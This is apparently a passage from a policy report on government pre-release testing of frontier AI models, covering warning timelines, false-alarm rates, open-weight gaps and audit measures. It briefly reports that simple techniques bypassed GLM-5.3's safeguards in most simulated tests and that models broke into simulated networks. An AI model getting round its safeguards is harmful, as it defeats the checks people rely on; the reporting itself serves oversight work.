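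Anthropic has drafted its own AI bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that under the bill, a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's decision would protect companies from the kind of order Anthropic received in June. However, officials would struggle to meet the bill's standard of risk before launch. A test can show that a model broke into a simulated company network, but that falls far short of proving an imminent risk of harm on this scale. A developer also has an obvious interest in making the standard hard to meet.

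The Atlantic Council proposed a more practical standard for models already on sale. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. An order restricting the model would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would carry out the safety review, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. Lawmakers could adapt this standard for unreleased models by replacing continuing harm with a test result officials had named in advance, such as the model breaking into a hardened network without help. Thirty days would then be long enough to check the result and improve a filter, but probably too short for most repairs.

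### Whether a warning is useless without a power to delay

When Trump signed the June order, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, argued that voluntary arrangements were not enough and that the government must be able to block dangerous releases. Without that power, if a minister learns on Friday that a dangerous model will launch on Tuesday and the developer refuses to delay it, the minister has four days to prepare the country. Aguirre's opponents can answer that defenders don't need a developer's permission to protect their own networks, and that Bessent and Powell needed no new law to warn the banks.

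Each side is right about some responses. A delay adds to the time available, so the condition for a successful warning becomes

**usable warning time + delay > response time**

where the delay is the number of days by which the developer postpones the release, voluntarily or under an order. The bank meeting took less than a day, so it could succeed with no delay at all. Repairs could not. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, officials who heard about it on 29 March would have had nine days, when 99% of the flaws it had found still needed fixing. In fact the public got no model of that class until 9 June. Anthropic's decision added 63 days, which is most of the time that defenders had.

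Warnings are therefore worth having even without a power to delay, but the slow repairs depend on somebody postponing the launch. A willing developer may do so on request. OpenAI agreed to such a request for GPT-5.6, but it did so within two weeks of seeing the government force a rival's models offline, so its agreement may not show that a request alone is enough. It might have agreed anyway, since it had already been working with officials on the release. British ministers can't order models offline, so they can't assume that a developer would agree to their request.

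A power to delay releases could also reduce the number of warnings governments receive. The Atlantic Council cautioned that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can be used against them. This is a serious worry because the warning about Mythos Preview came from its developer. But Anthropic wrote on the day of the suspension that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, so at least one company that volunteers warnings would evidently accept such a power. Legislators could reduce the risk further by also requiring companies to give testers access, so that a company gains less by staying silent.

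A government with firm power to delay one model still gains only limited time if other developers are close behind. By 20 May, 43 days after the Mythos announcement, American officials were also worried about OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A delay is also wasted if defenders can't use the time. CISA had no access to Mythos Preview for at least 55 of the 63 days before Fable 5's release, although Anthropic had already agreed to hold the model back and no law prevented sharing it with the agency.

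## How to judge whether the warning works

Before officials agree to a testing window, they can work out whether a warning is likely to arrive in time. For example, if set-up takes 3 days, testing 10, analysis 4, the developer's comments 2 and briefing 3, and none of the steps overlap, the minister hears the result after 22 days. These numbers are illustrative, though 10 days of testing fits the one to two weeks that AISI estimated in 2024 for a round of expert probing.

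The table shows how many days the minister would have before launch. A negative number means that the briefing comes after launch.

| | 30-day window | 14-day window | 7-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full process, 22 days | 8 | −8 | −15 |
| Testers prepare in advance, 20 days | 10 | −6 | −13 |
| Interim briefing on day 6 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Preparation and interim briefing on day 4 | 26 | 10 | 3 |

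Speeding up set-up, comments and briefing would not make the 14-day window workable, because testing and analysis alone would fill it.

The second row assumes that a training notice lets testers cut set-up from three days to one. That saves only two days of the window, so the notice may help more by letting ministries start on their response earlier.

An interim briefing makes the biggest difference. If officials get the results of three days of testing on day 6, they gain 16 days. With a 30-day window, they would have 24 days to respond, more than the 18 it took to get Fable 5 back online with a new filter. Waiting for the full process would leave them eight days, enough to call in the heads of the banks but not to build a filter. But three days of testing will produce more mistakes than ten days would.

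### How many alarms would be right

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, and one of them has a serious new capability. The test catches 80% of such models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In an average year, the minister would get 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones:

**share of alarms that are right = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1.9) ≈ 30%**

The minister would therefore see two or three alarms a year, and about seven in ten would be wrong. The test is still informative. Before testing, each model has a 5% chance of being the dangerous one. An alarm raises that to 30%, and a clean result lowers it to about 1.2%.

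The next table covers five years and 100 model releases, five of them dangerous. It assumes that an interim result flags 60% of the dangerous models and 20% of the others. In the last row, staff recheck every alarm with a different test, which confirms 90% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Dangerous models missed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
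| Interim result | 3 | 19 | 2 | 14% |
| Full test | 4 | 9.5 | 1 | 30% |
| Full test and recheck | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 65% |

A minister who waits for the recheck is right much more often but has less time to act. The response should therefore match the strength of the evidence. A 14% chance of serious danger easily justifies a phone call to the developer or a quiet warning to the National Cyber Security Centre. Asking a company to postpone a launch is a bigger step, and the minister might wait for the full result before doing so. The recheck also has to be a different test, because running the same faulty set-up twice will confirm the same mistake.

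An alarm is more likely to be correct when dangerous models are more common. If four of the 20 releases had a serious new capability, the same full test would produce 3.2 correct alarms a year and 1.6 false ones, so two-thirds would be correct. A minister who learned to ignore alarms when few models were dangerous could make a bad mistake by continuing to ignore them once more were.

### Models that never reach the testers

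Neither calculation covers models that testers don't receive before launch. The American framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Nolan pointed out that this excludes the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. There is no public record of a Chinese developer giving the American or British institute a model before release.

The American centre, CAISI, has instead tested Chinese models after their release. When NIST announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", a claim about competition rather than a warning. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and found it was the most capable Chinese model at the time. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May.

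The public waited longer for the assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release. But it gives Z.ai's stock-market value on 17 July, so the published version must have come out at least a month after the model.

GLM-5.3 followed in August, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can also try to remove its safeguards, so the exact percentage matters less than what the model can do without them.

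Kimi K3 was a partial exception. Moonshot released it on 16 July but planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The institutes had tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and had given it ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It completed one of those attempts. On the 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of them on average.

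This is good evidence that an interim briefing within a week is realistic, at least for hacking. The institutes described the tests as selective, and they could compare Kimi K3 with models they already knew. The interval before the weights came out also gave them a chance to test the model that did not depend on a formal access agreement. Moonshot left a similar interval when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and the weights became public 12 days later. That is too short for a full 22-day process, but an interim briefing on day 6 would leave six days before the weights came out.

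Western officials probably can't get a Chinese company to wait, so they would have to spend those days warning defenders. The company may still take precautions. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive skills as fears of AI-assisted hacking grew. By the company's figures, removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33% (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The precaution therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

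### The gap between closed and open models

Governments get another kind of notice about open models, because the strongest models have mostly been closed and open models have reached similar scores some months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this interval "preparation time" for defenders. AISI found an interval of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

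Other estimates vary with the test and the model. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures the time from the day a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights came out.

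| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, including hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
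| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind the leading American models depend on the tests used. The gap was about two months in DeepSeek's own results, eight months in CAISI's, which included private tests, and five months on AISI's short hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

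Officials should probably plan for the shortest credible gap for the ability that worries them, because repairing a hospital network two months early is a much smaller problem than repairing it two months late.

The gap adds to whatever warning a test of the closed model provides:

**days before an open equivalent = usable warning time + gap**

With a 14-day window and the full 22-day process, the minister hears about the closed model eight days after launch. If an open model catches up 64 days after that launch, the minister still has 56 days to prepare before anyone can download the same ability. Institutes therefore have a good reason to finish a test even after they have missed the launch.

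But the gap is only an average of past cases. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An open model could also be the first to acquire a dangerous ability, in biology for instance, leaving no earlier closed model to learn from.

### What an auditor should measure

Judging an institute by the dangers it catches would take many years. If there were one dangerous release a year and an institute caught four of the five in five years, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 28% to 99%. A successful warning also removes some of the evidence, because if hospitals repair their networks and no attack follows, nobody can be sure that one would have succeeded.

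An auditor can learn more, and sooner, by checking whether each step happened in time. The auditor would need the institute's confidential records but could publish the totals without revealing any company's launch plans.

| Measure | How to count it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases tested | Frontier models tested before launch, divided by all frontier releases, including open and foreign ones | Officials first use a model by downloading it or buying a subscription |
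| Median testing window | Days from working access to the first outside release, with zero for models that testers did not get | Testers report that they ran out of time or dropped planned tests |
| Share with a briefing before launch | Dated briefing notes, compared with release dates | The minister's only meeting before launch was with the developer |
| Share where testers had the final version | Version records from the institute and the developer | Scores change when staff repeat the tests on the public model |
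| Days from first alarming result to briefing | Test records, compared with briefing notes | Staff hold back the result until the full report is ready |
| Share of alarms that proved right | Alarms reviewed six months later against a definition set in advance | Almost every alarm is wrong, or none ever is |
| Dangers that someone else found first | Serious capabilities that officials learned of from a company, a customer or an attack | The institute had tested the model and raised no alarm |

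A record with no false alarms probably means that staff wait until they are certain before reporting, which delays warnings. The definition of a correct alarm has to be settled in advance because people will argue about it afterwards, as Anthropic and the White House did over Fable 5 in June.

The share of models tested before release can vary greatly depending on which releases are counted. There is some public evidence about government access for 16 closed-model launches from October 2024 to November 2026. Institutes reportedly got no early access to four of them, so they tested at most 12, or 75%. Adding only the five Chinese models from Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.3 lowers the maximum to 12 of 21, or 57%. Counting all open releases would lower it further.

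Institutes and developers could also improve a single number without improving the warning. A developer can lengthen the median window by handing over an early checkpoint, and an institute can raise its share of releases tested by spending two days on each. Reading the measures together makes this harder to hide. Multiplying three of them gives a rough overall figure:

**chance of a timely warning = share tested × catch rate × share briefed in time**

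Suppose an institute tests 60% of releases, catches 80% of the dangerous models among them, and briefs the minister before launch in half of those cases. The minister then gets a timely warning about 24% of dangerous models. Raising the catch rate to 90% would increase that to 27%, while briefing the minister before launch every time would double it to 48%. This calculation assumes that tested and untested models are equally likely to be dangerous, which is too pessimistic if the untested ones are mostly months behind the most advanced models. Even so, an institute with numbers like these should improve its timing before it builds a better test.

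### What researchers proposed in 2024

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which drew on interviews with 66 experts, proposed an early-warning system for the United States based on how security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who discovered a dangerous ability in a model, whether a developer, an outside tester or a whistleblower, would report it to a single government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to agencies that could respond, before the public heard about them. The paper also called for legal deadlines, citing existing cyber rules that give companies 72 hours to report an incident and federal agencies one hour.

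The proposal estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. False alarms would be a bigger problem at that scale. If almost all of 1,000 reports were harmless and the coordinator wrongly passed on 10% of them, the agencies would get nearly 100 false alarms a year. The proposal covered part of this problem, warning that a vague definition would lead companies to report too much for fear of liability.

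It also included a fictional example, in which a developer discovers partway through training that a model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the finding, agencies use the model to find and repair flaws, and a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, to little effect. The measured gap in hacking ability is now about six months. In the real case of Mythos Preview, CISA spent about two of those six months waiting for access.

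The United States has adopted parts of the design. It still has no single coordinator, because Executive Order 14409 split the work among several agencies. The TRAINS Taskforce resembles the proposed working groups of agencies. Project Glasswing put into practice the advice that developers should help defenders use a dangerous ability first, although a company ran it. President Trump set back compulsory reporting by rescinding Order 14110, and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would cover incidents rather than newly discovered abilities. Funding is also short. CAISI's whole budget is $10 million, only slightly more than the amount proposed for the coordinator alone.

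*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on warnings from inside a company. In one of its scenarios, employees know that a model has become dangerous but don't know whom in government to call. The paper recommends regular official interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by people who understand AI, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The independent assessors in the FRONTIER Act come closest to such auditors, but that bill has not passed.

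More recently, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal body that would accredit private auditors, pay them from fees that companies opt into, and assign them to developers, so companies could no longer pick a lenient auditor. However, the body would have to assign the auditor before the model was ready, or the paperwork would use up days of the testing window.

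Wasil and colleagues also wanted the government to agree in advance on triggers for an emergency response and to hold regular drills. Neither the American nor the British government has published such triggers for test results. A drill would be easy to arrange because an institute could use a model already on sale, pretend that it will launch in 14 days, and time every step until a minister makes a decision. Officials could then replace the illustrative 22 days with a measured figure before they negotiate the next testing window.
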